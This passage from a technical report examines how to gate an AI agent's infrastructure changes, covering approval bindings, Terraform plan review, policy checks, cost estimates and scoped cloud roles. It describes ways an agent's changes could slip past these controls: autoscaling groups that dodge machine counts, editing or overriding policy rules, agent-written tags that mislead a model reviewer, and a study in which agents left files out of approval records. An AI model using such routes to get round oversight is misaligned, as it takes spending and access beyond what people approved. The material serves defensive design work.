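- The binding is exact if F = B, so that changes to unrelated files don't end the approval either.

Some tools load every file in a directory, as Terraform does with a module. For these tools, a sound binding must also cover the list of files in that directory. Otherwise the agent could add a file that defines 198 machines, and every recorded digest would still match.

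Hossen compares four kinds of binding. A **single-file binding** records one file's path and digest. A **file-set binding** records one digest for a set of files. The gate computes it by hashing each file, sorting the hashes by path and hashing the combined list. A **manifest binding** records the digest of a manifest, a file that lists other files with their digests, as a lockfile does. A **commit binding** records a commit, and the pipeline runs exactly that commit.

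The table shows how they apply to an approval that should stay valid while the repository changes. The last column is based on the 5,251 commits in Hossen's history study, assuming that the file set and the manifest contain exactly the authority set.

| Binding | Stops a later edit to the approved file | Stops a later edit to a module | Stops a new file in the module's directory | Commits that end the approval, per 100 |
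|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single file | Yes | No | No | About 5 |
| File set | Yes | Yes, if the set includes the module | Yes, if the set binds the directory | About 10 |
| Manifest | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed | Yes, if the manifest lists the directory | About 10 |
| Whole commit | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

There may be fewer new requests than the last column suggests, because the gate checks only when something is about to run. If ten commits change the authority set between two deployments, they need only one approval.

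A file-set or manifest binding covers only the files it lists. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, point out that hashing an incomplete manifest authenticates an incomplete statement. Among the public skills they examined (packages of instructions and files for agents), 526 had bundled files, and only 21 of those named every bundled file by its exact path. The other 505 aren't necessarily faulty, since a skill can refer to a whole folder, but a gate could not copy a complete list from their text.

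### How often the other files change

In the history study, Hossen looked at how often a commit changes something the run reads without changing the file presented for approval. Hossen searched GitHub for workflows and similar files that rely on other files, and chose 20 repositories. For each one, Hossen fixed the authority set by hand and examined up to 500 non-merge commits.

Of the 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking only that file would have missed the change. These commits came from ordinary development in 15 of the 20 repositories.

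The 54.6% is a rough figure. One repository, which deploys with Terraform, supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Resampling the 20 repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. The share also depends heavily on what the approved file relies on:

| What the other files determine | Commits that change the authority set | Approved file unchanged | Share of all commits that change the set |
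|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud roles and other permissions | 102 | 56 (55%) | 6% |
| What a release deploys | 184 | 145 (79%) | 17% |
| What a package contains | 81 | 46 (57%) | 11% |
| What a policy check allows | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2% |
| Workflow files that a generator writes | 24 | 1 (4%) | 4% |
| Workflow steps stored in the repository | 131 | 41 (31%) | 47% |

The first two rows matter most for cloud spending, and in both a single-file check misses more than half of the changes. The last column shows how often an approval would lapse if it were bound to the file set. The rate is low for policy checks, but an approval of a workflow whose steps are stored in the repository would lapse at almost every second commit.

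Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file relies on others, so the results don't describe repositories in general. The study also counts any change to a file's bytes, so some of the 296 commits may have only corrected a comment, while others may have changed what the run creates. Nobody may have approved anything in these repositories. The study measures how often a standing approval would have missed a change, not how often harm followed.

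The same numbers apply to path-based review rules. A rule that names only the approved file would have covered 246 of the 542 commits.

### Whether agents can list the files

Somebody has to list the files that a file-set binding covers. The agent is a natural candidate because it has read the repository, and agent products already let it describe the action that the user approves. The risk is that the agent, as the caller, then decides how much of its own request the gate will check.

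In June 2026, Hossen asked Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write approval records for four tasks. Three tasks (a Terraform deployment, a deployment with the Kubernetes installer Helm, and a policy decision) read several files. The fourth, a control, read only one. Each agent did each task eight times under each of four record formats, for 256 runs. Hossen excluded two runs in which Codex had read an earlier reference list in a neighbouring folder.

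When the format had room for only one file, both agents always recorded the approved file with a correct digest. Under another format, they could state that one file was not enough. They did so in 44 of the 48 runs on tasks that read several files, but also in 15 of the 16 control runs, so a gate can't use that statement to identify which approvals need a longer list.

The remaining 62 runs allowed a set of files. The digest was correct in 61 of the records, and 59 covered every file on Hossen's list that was in the agent's workspace. Twenty-four of those 59 were exact, and 35 included extra files, mostly because the agent had bound a whole directory. Including extra files is safe but causes unnecessary requests for approval.

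The results were least consistent for Terraform, where 16 runs on identical files with identical instructions produced **five different sets**:

| Agent | Files bound | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Exactly the 43 files on Hossen's list | 8 |
| Claude Code | Everything in the workspace | 3 |
| Claude Code | The workflow file and everything in the Terraform directory | 2 |
| Claude Code | Five workflow files and no Terraform files | 2 |
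| Claude Code | Every repository file, with a digest in the wrong format | 1 |

The two records without Terraform files are the dangerous ones. Each had a correct digest, so a gate that relied on it would have accepted any later change to the 42 Terraform files, including the edit that gave a role write access to the bucket. The agent had even written in its summaries that the workflow used Terraform.

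The task was harder than usual because the file that connects the workflow to the Terraform directory was missing from the workspace. Codex still bound all 42 Terraform files every time. Both models are older than the best current ones, and newer agents may well make fewer omissions. But any remaining omissions would be no easier to detect, because neither a digest nor a list of files shows a gate that something is missing.

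### Running exactly what somebody approved

The simplest remedy is to run exactly the approved commit. On GitHub, a run triggered by a push is tied to a commit, which the job normally checks out. This protection is lost if the workflow fetches a branch by name after the approval. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool, classifies this as a security error and recommends fetching by commit identifier instead. The reviewer must also have read that commit, not a newer version shown on the pull request's page.

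A commit binding doesn't suit an approval that is meant to last, such as a rule that lets an agent run `make deploy` for the next month. The next commit would end it, and a request after every commit would invite approval fatigue. For these approvals, Hossen recommends that the gate compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify. There are three such sources:

- The tool can report what it read. A saved Terraform plan, for example, contains the configuration from which Terraform computed it.
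- The repository can contain a manifest that people review. The approval binds the manifest too, so an agent that removes a file from it also ends the approval.
- The gate can bind whole directories, such as `deploy.yml` together with everything under `terraform/`.

A directory rule is the easiest to set up, but it can miss files stored elsewhere. In two of Hossen's three multi-file tasks, one relevant file was outside the directories that held the rest, and the team would have to add it by name. The agent's own list can help find such files. If it includes a file missing from the gate's list, somebody should check whether the run reads that file.

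The pipeline must run the same copy of the files that the gate checked. If the gate checks the agent's working folder and the command starts there a minute later, the agent can change a file in between.

### Changes outside the repository

Even an approval bound to a commit covers only what is in the repository. Hossen's property leaves out runner images, package registries, third-party actions, secrets and cloud state. For example, if a team stores the machine count as a variable in GitHub's environment settings, somebody can raise it from 2 to 200 without a commit. Similarly, a configuration that looks up the newest machine image can start different software next week even if its files haven't changed.

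Actions are ready-made workflow steps, and a workflow often refers to them by a tag that the publisher can move to different code. GitHub (2025) introduced a policy that lets administrators require a fixed commit for each action. That fixes the action itself, but an action can call other actions. In its March roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that these remain hard to see and announced a section in the workflow file that locks all of them. Hossen's references list the lockfile format as a public preview in October 2026.

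Another approach is to **record the expected effects** of a run as well as its files. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared 111 approval records with what the approved commands did and found that 40 omitted at least one type of effect. In one case, an approved command to install packages also ran a script and wrote a file. When they added predicted effects to the records of 17 workflows before execution, the number of omitted effects fell from 10 to 3.

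Their categories are broad, such as file changes and network access, so a run that creates two machines and one that creates 200 could produce identical records. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if two runs have identical records but require different decisions, no rule based only on the record can be sure of getting both right. For a gate to allow two machines and stop 200, the record must therefore include the number of machines or something that determines it.

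An approval can also be tied to the conditions at the time it was given. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which an approval lapses if the relevant state changes before execution. If somebody approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the payment can't go ahead on the old approval. For the shop, an approval to create ten test machines could lapse if ten were already running. In this system, each approval also works only once, even if the run crashes, so a retry could not use it to create a second batch.

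## Plan review, policy checks and cost estimates before provisioning

A Terraform plan lists every machine that Terraform itself will create in a run, so a gate can count them before they exist. People can review the plan, and software can estimate its cost or test it against rules.

### Reading a plan

When the agent raises the machine count in example-org/shop from 2 to 200, `terraform plan` prints something like this, shortened here:

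```
  + create

  # aws_instance.worker[2] will be created
  + resource "aws_instance" "worker" {
      + ami           = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
      + id            = (known after apply)
      + instance_type = "c5.24xlarge"
      + private_ip    = (known after apply)
    }

  (197 more blocks like this one)

Plan: 198 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Terraform numbers the machines from 0, so the two existing machines are `worker[0]` and `worker[1]`, and the plan adds `worker[2]` through `worker[199]`. In the plan, `+` marks a resource that Terraform will create, `~` one it will change in place, `-` one it will destroy, and `-/+` one it will destroy and replace.

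The last line counts each replacement as one addition and one destruction. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, replacing a single resource is reported as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". If the agent's commit also changed the machine image, Terraform would replace the two old machines, and the shop's summary would read "200 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy".

That summary is the quickest way to notice the mistake, but it comes at the end of the plan. A full block for one machine can run to dozens of lines, so a reviewer may have to scroll past thousands of lines to reach the summary. The summary also doesn't distinguish between kinds of resources, so a plan for 198 DNS records, which cost almost nothing, would end with the same line.

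### Applying the plan that somebody reviewed

A pipeline can apply the saved plan that somebody reviewed, or it can create a new plan and apply that. The new plan can differ from the reviewed one even if nobody has made another commit.

Suppose the 200 machines are running and a developer proposes changing a DNS record. The plan reads "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy", and a reviewer approves it. A colleague then deletes 198 machines by hand to stop the spending but forgets to update the configuration file. If the pipeline applies the saved plan, Terraform changes only the DNS record. If it generates a new plan, Terraform also recreates the 198 machines, at $792 an hour, even though the log records approval only for a DNS change.

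Terraform rejects a saved plan if its records, kept in a state file, have changed since it made the plan. According to an explanation in kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each new version of the state file gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan contains the number it was based on. If two pull requests both have plans based on serial 41, applying the first normally produces serial 42, and Terraform then rejects the second as stale.

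The check compares only state files, not the resources actually running in the cloud. The colleague's deletions didn't change the serial number, so Terraform still accepted the saved DNS plan. That was harmless, but Terraform would also apply a saved plan for 198 machines if somebody had already started 198 by hand to clear the backlog.

The check can also reject a plan when nothing important has changed. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, gives the example of an operation that edits only the state, such as `terraform import`. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one open plan at a time, which avoids most such rejections. If a plan goes stale, the pipeline should request a new approval after planning again, because the first approval doesn't cover the new plan.

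Many teams never review the plan that runs. The plan shown on a pull request is usually speculative, and the runner computes another after the merge. HashiCorp advises people to check that final plan too, because other changes made in the meantime can alter its effect. A team that applies automatically on merge skips this step.

Saved plans also need protection between the review and the apply. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats any plan file passed to it as approved, even if the plan deletes resources. The pipeline must therefore ensure that the file is the one the reviewer saw, for instance by recording its digest, and store the file where the agent can't replace it.

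### What a plan leaves out

Even the right plan is an incomplete account of what will happen. Its main omissions are:

- **Values known only after the apply.** The cloud provider assigns these, as with the machine's identifier and address in the sample. The summary line can also be wrong because of them. Spacelift's *Terraform Plan shows changes that are not applied* (2024) describes a plan with four changes, of which Terraform made only one.
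- **Machines that another service adds.** An autoscaler or AWS Batch can create machines long after the apply. A later plan may not mention them either. IBM, which owns HashiCorp, explains that newer versions of Terraform note outside changes only if they relate to something the plan would modify.
- **What start-up scripts do.** The plan can show that a machine has a new script. It can't show that the script will submit 500 jobs to a scheduler.
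- **Charges that depend on use.** A plan for a storage bucket doesn't reveal how much data people will put in it.
- **Effects outside the state.** These include anything that code does while Terraform is planning. They also include the results of Terraform actions, which HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* describes as operations that leave the resource state unchanged, such as calling an AWS Lambda function.

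Terraform actions at least appear in the plan. An example plan in *Jugar con Terraform en local con LocalStack* shows nothing to add, change or destroy, followed by "Actions: 1 to invoke". But the reviewer still has to find out what the invoked Lambda function does, because the function could start any number of machines if its own role allows it.

The omission most relevant to the shop is the second, because a plan that adds a single resource can permit hundreds of machines. Instead of raising the count, the agent could create an autoscaling group:

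```
  # aws_autoscaling_group.orders will be created
  + resource "aws_autoscaling_group" "orders" {
      + max_size = 400
      + min_size = 2
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The apply starts two machines, which together cost $8 an hour. If a scaling rule or a cluster's autoscaler controls the group, it can later grow to 400 machines and $1,600 an hour without another plan. If the agent had set `min_size` to 400, AWS would have started all 400 immediately, and the summary line would still have shown "1 to add".

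### Estimating the cost

HCP Terraform can estimate costs between the plan and the apply, but HashiCorp's *Cost estimation overview* says this feature is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, HCP Terraform uses the settings in the plan to price each resource it supports, then adds up the prices. It shows the hourly cost, the monthly cost and the change from the current month's figure.

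Changing the worker count from 2 to 200 adds 198 machines. At the example's price of $4 an hour and 730 hours a month, they cost 198 × $4 × 730 = $578,160 a month. A reviewer who overlooks `worker_count = 200` is much less likely to overlook that figure.

The estimate for the autoscaling group would be $0, because HashiCorp's *AWS resources included in cost estimation* does not include autoscaling groups among the resource types that incur a cost. AWS charges for the machines in the group rather than the group itself, but those machines aren't in the plan. Lambda functions and storage buckets also have no listed cost, although both can become expensive with heavy use. AWS Batch compute environments aren't on the list at all, and newer machine types may have no price.

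By default, the reviewer sees only the monthly total and has to expand the estimate to find the resources that HCP Terraform couldn't price. A low total can mean the change is cheap or that most of its resources have no estimate.

Monthly figures can also be far too high for temporary resources. Ten test machines at the same price would appear as $29,200 a month, even if a pipeline deletes them after two hours and they actually cost $80. Frequent false alarms like this would add to approval fatigue.

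### A rule that blocks the 200 machines

A policy check applies a written rule to every plan, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a number. Sentinel is HashiCorp's system for writing such rules, and Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source alternative that uses the Rego language. HCP Terraform can run either one on a plan before the apply. A team with its own pipeline can also convert a saved plan to JSON and have a program check it.

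In plain pseudocode, a rule for the shop could be:

```
machines = number of aws_instance resources after the apply
increase = estimated rise in monthly cost

if machines > 20 or increase > $25,000:
    block the run
otherwise:
    allow the run
```

The table shows the result for three changes, each starting from two machines.

| Change | `machines` | `increase` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from 2 to 10 | 10 | $23,360 | Allowed |
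| Count from 2 to 200 | 200 | $578,160 | Blocked |
| New autoscaling group with a maximum of 400 | 2 | $0 | Allowed |

The third change should not pass. The rule counts only the two machines that already exist, because the group's machines aren't `aws_instance` resources in the plan. The cost condition doesn't help, because the estimate also leaves out the group's machines. At full size, the group would cost $1,168,000 a month.

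The team can repair the rule by adding each group's maximum size to the machine count, but the rule then also needs to cover Kubernetes node groups, Batch environments and any resource types AWS adds later. A safer design blocks any plan that contains a resource type the rule can't count or a maximum size that is known only after the apply. This will block some harmless changes until somebody extends the rule.

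The rule counts all the machines that would exist after the apply, because a limit of 20 new machines per plan would let the agent reach 200 in ten pull requests. HashiCorp's sample cost rule has this weakness. It blocks any run that adds more than $100 a month but would allow 50 runs that each add $99. A limit on the total still covers only one workspace, so 20 services with their own workspaces could have 20 machines each, or 400 together.

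In HCP Terraform, the combined rule has to be a Sentinel policy, because OPA policies can't read cost estimates there. OPA could still enforce the limit on machines. Sentinel has two modes, and only the standard one, called a policy check, can read the estimates.

HashiCorp has added a third system, Terraform policy (tfpolicy). InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026) reported its public beta in July. According to HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy*, it can block unapproved providers and modules before Terraform downloads them, which keeps some unwanted code from running during a plan. It can also test resources after deployment, when values missing from the plan are available. These later tests can detect a breach of a spending limit but not prevent it, because the machines are already running.

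### Who can override or edit a rule

An advisory rule warns people but lets the run continue, whereas a mandatory rule stops it. The three systems use slightly different names, as listed in HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in Terraform Enterprise*:

| System | Warns only | Stops the run, but somebody may override it | Stops the run until somebody fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Advisory | Soft mandatory | Hard mandatory |
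| OPA | Advisory | Mandatory | None |
| Terraform policy | Advisory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |

Sentinel policies are advisory by default, according to HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*. If the team writes the rule for the shop but leaves the level unchanged, HCP Terraform reports a failure and can still create the 200 machines. A person who reads the warning might cancel the run, but an automatic apply doesn't wait for anyone to read it.

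Organisation administrators can let every team member override a soft mandatory Sentinel rule, or only certain managers. Anyone with the "Manage Policy Overrides" permission can override OPA's mandatory rules. An agent that uses the access token of someone with override rights may therefore be able to override the rule that has just stopped its own change.

HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* describes an option that lets authorised users override every rule in a set, including "hard mandatory" ones, although *Enforcement Levels* states that the only way around a hard mandatory rule is to remove it. Florian, in *Hard-mandatory policies can be overridden*, reports being surprised by an override while preparing a customer demonstration. HashiCorp lists the option as a feature of policy evaluations, Sentinel's other mode, so a cost rule in the standard mode appears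 to be unaffected.

An agent that can edit a rule doesn't need permission to override it. HCP Terraform can load rules from a repository and automatically uses the new version after a push to the tracked branch. If the shop's rules are in the same repository as its Terraform files, one merge could raise both the machine count and the limit from 20 to 500. Keeping the rules in a separate repository that the agent can't write to prevents this.

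The limit can also change without an edit to the rule file if the Sentinel rule reads its maximum from a parameter in HCP Terraform's settings. Similarly, in one case in Hossen's study, an edit to a settings file loosened an unchanged policy check. Administrators can also exclude a workspace from a set of rules. HashiCorp's *Policy enforcement overview* notes that Sentinel and OPA work only with workspaces, not with Stacks, another way of organising infrastructure in HCP Terraform. If the team moves its configuration to a Stack, it needs to rewrite the rule for Terraform policy.

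### Two vendors' case for a gate in the platform

HashiCorp argued in 2026 that the platform that performs agents' infrastructure changes should also check them. It said an agent can generate files, plan, read the errors and retry until it wrongly concludes that its change is correct. The agent should therefore propose changes, while policy checks and human approval in HCP Terraform determine which ones run. HashiCorp claims that an agent without rights to override or administer policies can't get past a mandatory rule, because the platform enforces it.

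HashiCorp sells the platform it recommends and gives no measurements of how often its gate stops bad changes, but its reasoning is sound. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to create more than 20 machines may fail if the agent misreads it, follows a planted comment or decides that the backlog justifies an exception. A rule on the runner applies in all three cases, but only to changes that go through the runner and that the rule recognises. The autoscaling group would go through the runner and still pass, because the rule wouldn't recognise it.

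Pulumi, a competitor of HashiCorp, offers a similar design with its agent Pulumi Neo. According to InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure*, Pulumi says Neo writes infrastructure code, previews the effects, applies policy checks and opens pull requests for people to review. This too is a vendor's claim without published test results.

The two designs differ in whose permissions the agent has. HashiCorp recommends giving each agent its own identity, restricted to one project. Pulumi Neo works within the permissions of the user who started it. A junior developer therefore can't gain an administrator's rights through Neo, but Neo has wide access when an administrator starts it.

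### Language models as plan reviewers

A language model might flag something a fixed rule misses, such as a maximum of 400 machines for a shop that has never needed more than ten. No published test appears to measure how often models catch unreasonable numbers or costs in real plans, but studies of related tasks give a rough idea.

The closest evidence comes from the way Barrak and colleagues sorted their infrastructure pull requests. They had GPT-6 Luna read each change and label what it did and which kind of resource it affected, then compared its answers with those of two researchers on 240 pull requests. The model got the type of change right in 85% of cases and the kind of resource in 76%. It was also reliable enough at recognising broader permissions for the researchers to draw conclusions from those labels, with precision and recall of at least 70%. (Precision is the share of the model's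 alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds.)

Those results are good enough for sorting thousands of pull requests but not for acting as the sole approver. At 70% recall, the minimum the researchers accepted, a reviewer would miss three in ten changes that broaden permissions. The sample contained only three changes that clearly destroyed important data or systems, too few to test detection of such changes. The labels also don't reflect cost, since a change from 2 machines to 3 and one from 2 to 200 would both count as "modify".

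Step-by-step instructions can help a model find many more security weaknesses. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure machines. Of these scripts, 341 had a known security weakness. When asked generally for a security review, GPT-4o found 42% of the weaknesses and Gemini found 51%. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o found 88% in the Ansible scripts and 94% in the Puppet scripts, while Gemini found 59% and 81%.

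The detailed instructions didn't help with every type of mistake. With the general request, GPT-4o found two of the five Ansible scripts that gave administrator rights by default, but with the detailed instructions it found only one. Five scripts are too few to establish a pattern, and current models are much stronger than these two. Still, the results suggest that a team should test its reviewer on each type of mistake separately, because a good average can hide poor performance on the type that matters most.

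A model may also work better as part of a larger system. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, used a language model to describe code changes along fixed dimensions and a separate classifier to predict which would cause incidents. The system had 92.6% precision and 78.8% recall, and did better than language models that judged the risk directly. About 5% of past commits had caused incidents. At that rate, the system would miss about 11 of the 50 risky commits in every 1,000. The researchers also found that including the number of changed lines made predictions worse, which is consistent with the shop example, where changing one line is enough to add 198 machines.

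Human review is not a perfect standard either. *SENTRY* (2026), which describes a system for assessing technology changes at financial institutions, reports that a change request gets about ten minutes of review on average and has about four approvers. Its account of this process gives no figure for how many bad changes they catch. The system is meant to replace questionnaires in which people rate the risk of their own changes. An agent's pull request description is a similar self-assessment, so an AI reviewer should judge the plan first and treat the description as a claim to check.

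The plan also contains text that the agent chose, such as resource names and tags. A tag that reads "approved-load-test" might lead a model to treat 400 machines as already approved. The team should therefore let the model raise objections or send a plan to a person, but not override a mandatory rule. Ordinary code is better for counting machines and adding up prices because it gives the same answer every time.

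The team has to remove secrets from plans before sending them to an outside model. Terraform hides sensitive variables in its normal output, but HashiCorp warns that saved plans and their JSON versions contain them in plain text.

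## Limiting what the pipeline, runner or scheduler may do for an agent

Plan reviews and policy checks don't reduce the permissions of the runner's cloud role, so a harmful change that gets past them can still use all of those permissions. Narrowing the role limits what such a change can do.

### Hardy's remedy and the runner's role

According to Hardy, Tymshare first tried a smaller fix than capabilities, a system call that let the compiler choose between the user's authority and its own licence each time it opened a file. If the compiler chose the user's authority for debugging output, an attempt to write to BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

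A capability names a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler holds one for STAT, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for BILL therefore cannot pass one to make the compiler write there.

When a cloud role is attached to a runner, the commit names the resources and the role supplies the right to create them. A line such as `worker_count = 200` grants no rights itself, and anyone who can get it merged uses the same role. In a capability design, the request would come with a right to create, say, ten machines for two hours, and the runner would have no right of its own to create more.

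Including such a right in a commit as a secret token would be unsafe, because anyone who can read the repository could copy the token. The right would have to work only for that commit, and the cloud provider would have to check which commit it was being used for. The pipelines described earlier don't do this for cloud access, so teams can only approximate it by splitting the runner's standing role into smaller ones and restricting when each is available.

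### Separate roles for each stage

HashiCorp instructs teams that give HCP Terraform separate roles for plans and applies to tie each role to its phase, with trust conditions that end in `run_phase:plan` and `run_phase:apply`. These conditions matter more than the workspace's settings because the settings only determine which role HCP Terraform requests. If the apply role's condition ends in `run_phase:*`, code that gets a plan's token could use it to obtain the apply role.

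A read-only role for plans stops the agent's script from launching a test machine, but the apply role still creates all 198 extra machines once somebody merges the change. Similarly, reserving a GitHub role for main or a protected environment stops unmerged code from using it, but merged code can still do everything the role allows.

Example conditions from AWS separate the two phases but use wildcards for the project and workspace. Any workspace in the organisation can therefore obtain the apply role, including one that manages only the documentation site. An agent that can get changes applied in that workspace could create machines for the shop.

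The shop's tests still need ten machines before a merge. An administrator could create a test autoscaling group with a maximum size of 10 and give branch jobs a role that can only change the number of machines in that group. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling identity-based policy examples* shows how to restrict this permission to groups with particular names. If the agent changes `machines = 10` to 200, AWS refuses the request because it exceeds the group's maximum.

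The tests then run on at most ten machines however often the agent pushes, so they cost at most $40 an hour instead of $800. This role resembles the compiler's capability for STAT because it gives access to one object for one purpose. But simultaneous test runs have to share the ten machines, and a test with a good reason to use 40 has to wait for an administrator.

The apply role is harder to limit because it has to create new resources. Cloud permissions can sometimes limit amounts. For example, AWS's examples include a condition that stops a caller from setting an Auto Scaling group's maximum size above 10. But the condition applies to each group separately, so the runner could still create 20 groups of 10.

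A caller that creates a group from a launch template (a stored description of a machine) also needs the general permission to start machines. Unless something else restricts that permission, the runner could start all 200 machines directly. AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* describes how to restrict the permission to particular parameter values. If the role allowed only a machine type that costs $0.10 an hour, the agent's 200 machines would cost $20 an hour.

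### Ceilings on roles and accounts

A permission boundary is a policy that sets the maximum rights of a role without granting any. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the role can do only what both its own policies and the boundary allow. If the runner's boundary leaves out databases, the role can't create one even if its own policies are too broad. But the boundary has to let the runner create machines, because that is its job, so it wouldn't block the agent's 200 machines.

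Boundaries are more useful for roles that the runner creates. An infrastructure file can define a role and attach it to a new machine, which gives programs on that machine the role's rights. If the runner may create any role, the agent's file could define one with more rights than the runner has.

An example from AWS shows how to prevent this. An administrator lets a colleague create users only if each one gets a particular permissions boundary, which the colleague can't remove. A team can set the same condition for roles that a Terraform runner creates. Even so, some of the new users in the example can reach storage that the colleague can't, and AWS concludes that the administrator effectively trusts the colleague with that storage. By the same reasoning, the agent can effectively do everything the new roles can.

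A policy attached to a stored secret or other resource can give a running session access that the boundary does not list. The boundary blocks that access only if it explicitly denies it.

Organisation-wide denials, which AWS calls service control policies (SCPs), are broader. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they restrict every user and role in the accounts they cover, including administrators. AWS's *Service control policy examples* describes them as "coarse-grained guardrails". If the shop's organisation denies the large machine type in the Terraform file, the runner can no longer create those workers, but it can still create 200 machines of a permitted type.

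SCPs don't apply to the organisation's management account, so they don't restrict a runner there. They also don't apply to service-linked roles, the predefined roles that some AWS services use. The autoscaling service creates machines with such a role, according to AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, and AWS Batch has one too. An SCP that denies new machines could therefore stop Terraform from starting them directly, but not stop an existing autoscaling group from growing or Batch from adding machines for the agent's 500 tasks.

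AWS's *How do I allow EKS Auto Mode, ECS Managed Instances, and Lambda* warns that the same denial can stop those three services from obtaining machines, and explains how to make exceptions for them. Each exception is sensible, but an agent with access to an exempted service can still use it as a deputy to start machines.

### A separate identity and a separate account

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises giving each type of agent its own role, tagging that role, and blocking tagged agents from using people's roles. It lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a mistake, because nobody can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the person acted.

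A separate cloud identity for the agent in the container does not change what it can provision, because the agent makes no cloud requests. The runner makes them, and its role has no agent tag, so a rule that forbids tagged agents to create machines would let the runner create all 200.

AWS's automatic labeling of agents' requests has the same limitation. AWS adds two labels to requests that pass through its own MCP servers, and administrators can write rules that check for these labels. In its guidance on agent access, AWS acknowledges that the labels are missing when an agent uses a shell command instead. They are also missing when a pipeline makes the request.

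If an agent has its own GitHub identity and trust conditions can test which account started a run, the agent's jobs can receive a role with fewer permissions than developers' jobs receive, at least until a developer merges the agent's commit.

A team can also give each agent or task **its own cloud account**, and let the agent's pipeline jobs assume roles only in that account. The agent could still create as many machines as the account's quotas allow, but it couldn't change production, and its costs would appear on a separate bill. Because SCPs apply to whole accounts, the team could also forbid all but the smallest machines there without affecting the shop.

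This separation fails if a role in the agent's account can assume a role in production. It also works better for experiments and tests than for changes to the shop's own infrastructure, which eventually have to happen in the production account.

### Requests that carry the caller's rights

AWS already passes a caller's rights from one service to the next. In the example from AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), a role named `data-reader` downloads an encrypted file. The storage service sends a decryption request to AWS's key service, which checks whether `data-reader` may use the key. If not, the download fails, even if the storage service itself may use the key.

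By default, CloudFormation also uses the caller's rights. But according to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*, requests carry the labels of a forwarded session even when CloudFormation uses a service role, so you can't tell from the labels alone whose rights were used to create a machine.

AWS's hosting service for agents, AgentCore, checks a user's token and returns a new one that identifies both the agent and the user. A service that receives the new token can check both identities, and the agent never holds the user's credentials. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes delegated sessions, which can restrict the user's rights but not extend them.

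These mechanisms start from an authenticated request by a known caller, but a runner starts from a commit, which can involve several identities. Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who created the commit. Whoever makes the commit can set both fields to any text, although a signature can help verify them. GitHub separately records who approved and merged the pull request.

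Suppose Alice gives the agent a task, the agent writes the commit, Bob approves it, and a third developer, Carol, merges it. The team would have to decide whose rights the runner should use:

| Rights the runner uses | Result for the change to 200 machines |
|---|---|
| The agent's | Refused, along with every other infrastructure change the agent writes |
| Alice's | Allowed if Alice may create machines, even if Alice never asked for 200 |
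| Bob's | Allowed or refused depending on which colleague happened to review it |
| Carol's | Allowed if Carol may create machines, even if Carol only pressed the merge button |

If the agent uses Alice's account, nobody can tell the first two cases apart. One apply can also combine several merges, so the same run may include the agent's 198 machines and Bob's DNS record. For a scheduled run, the person who requested the work may have left the company.

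### When both must have the right

A stricter rule would let the deputy do only what both it and the requester may do. For agent A and deputy D, the allowed actions are:

Allowed(A, D) = Priv(A) ∩ Priv(D)

This rule prevents a confused deputy under Gallo's four conditions, because D never uses a privilege that A lacks. It also blocks legitimate work. Because the agent has no cloud rights, the intersection contains none, and the runner can't even create two machines the whole team has approved.

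The team could fix that by giving the agent permission to create machines. But the agent would then need its own cloud credentials, which it could use to start machines without a commit or a review. The strict rule therefore works against the main reason for using a pipeline. If the agent acts as Alice and Alice is an administrator, the rule is instead too permissive, because the intersection is then everything the runner can do.

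Gallo's broader test, what the requester is entitled to cause, avoids both faults. If Cause(A) is the set of those actions, the rule becomes:

Allowed(A, D) = Cause(A) ∩ Priv(D)

The team could then entitle the agent to have the pipeline create up to ten test machines, without letting the agent create any itself. The pipeline would create ten and refuse to create 200. This is a better rule, but somebody has to write an entitlement for every agent and translate "may change the shop's repository" into specific cloud operations and amounts. Getting that translation right is most of the work for a pipeline, but Gallo takes it as given and classes an overly generous one as a policy error.

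### Proposals from 2026

Gallo extends the idea to chains of services and agents. If Cᵢ is the authority at step i, each later step may keep or reduce it:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

If a merge starts with the right to create ten machines, the runner can pass on the right to create ten or fewer. Each step must also come with proof that it follows from the one before. Gallo proves that a confused deputy can't occur in a chain that obeys both rules.

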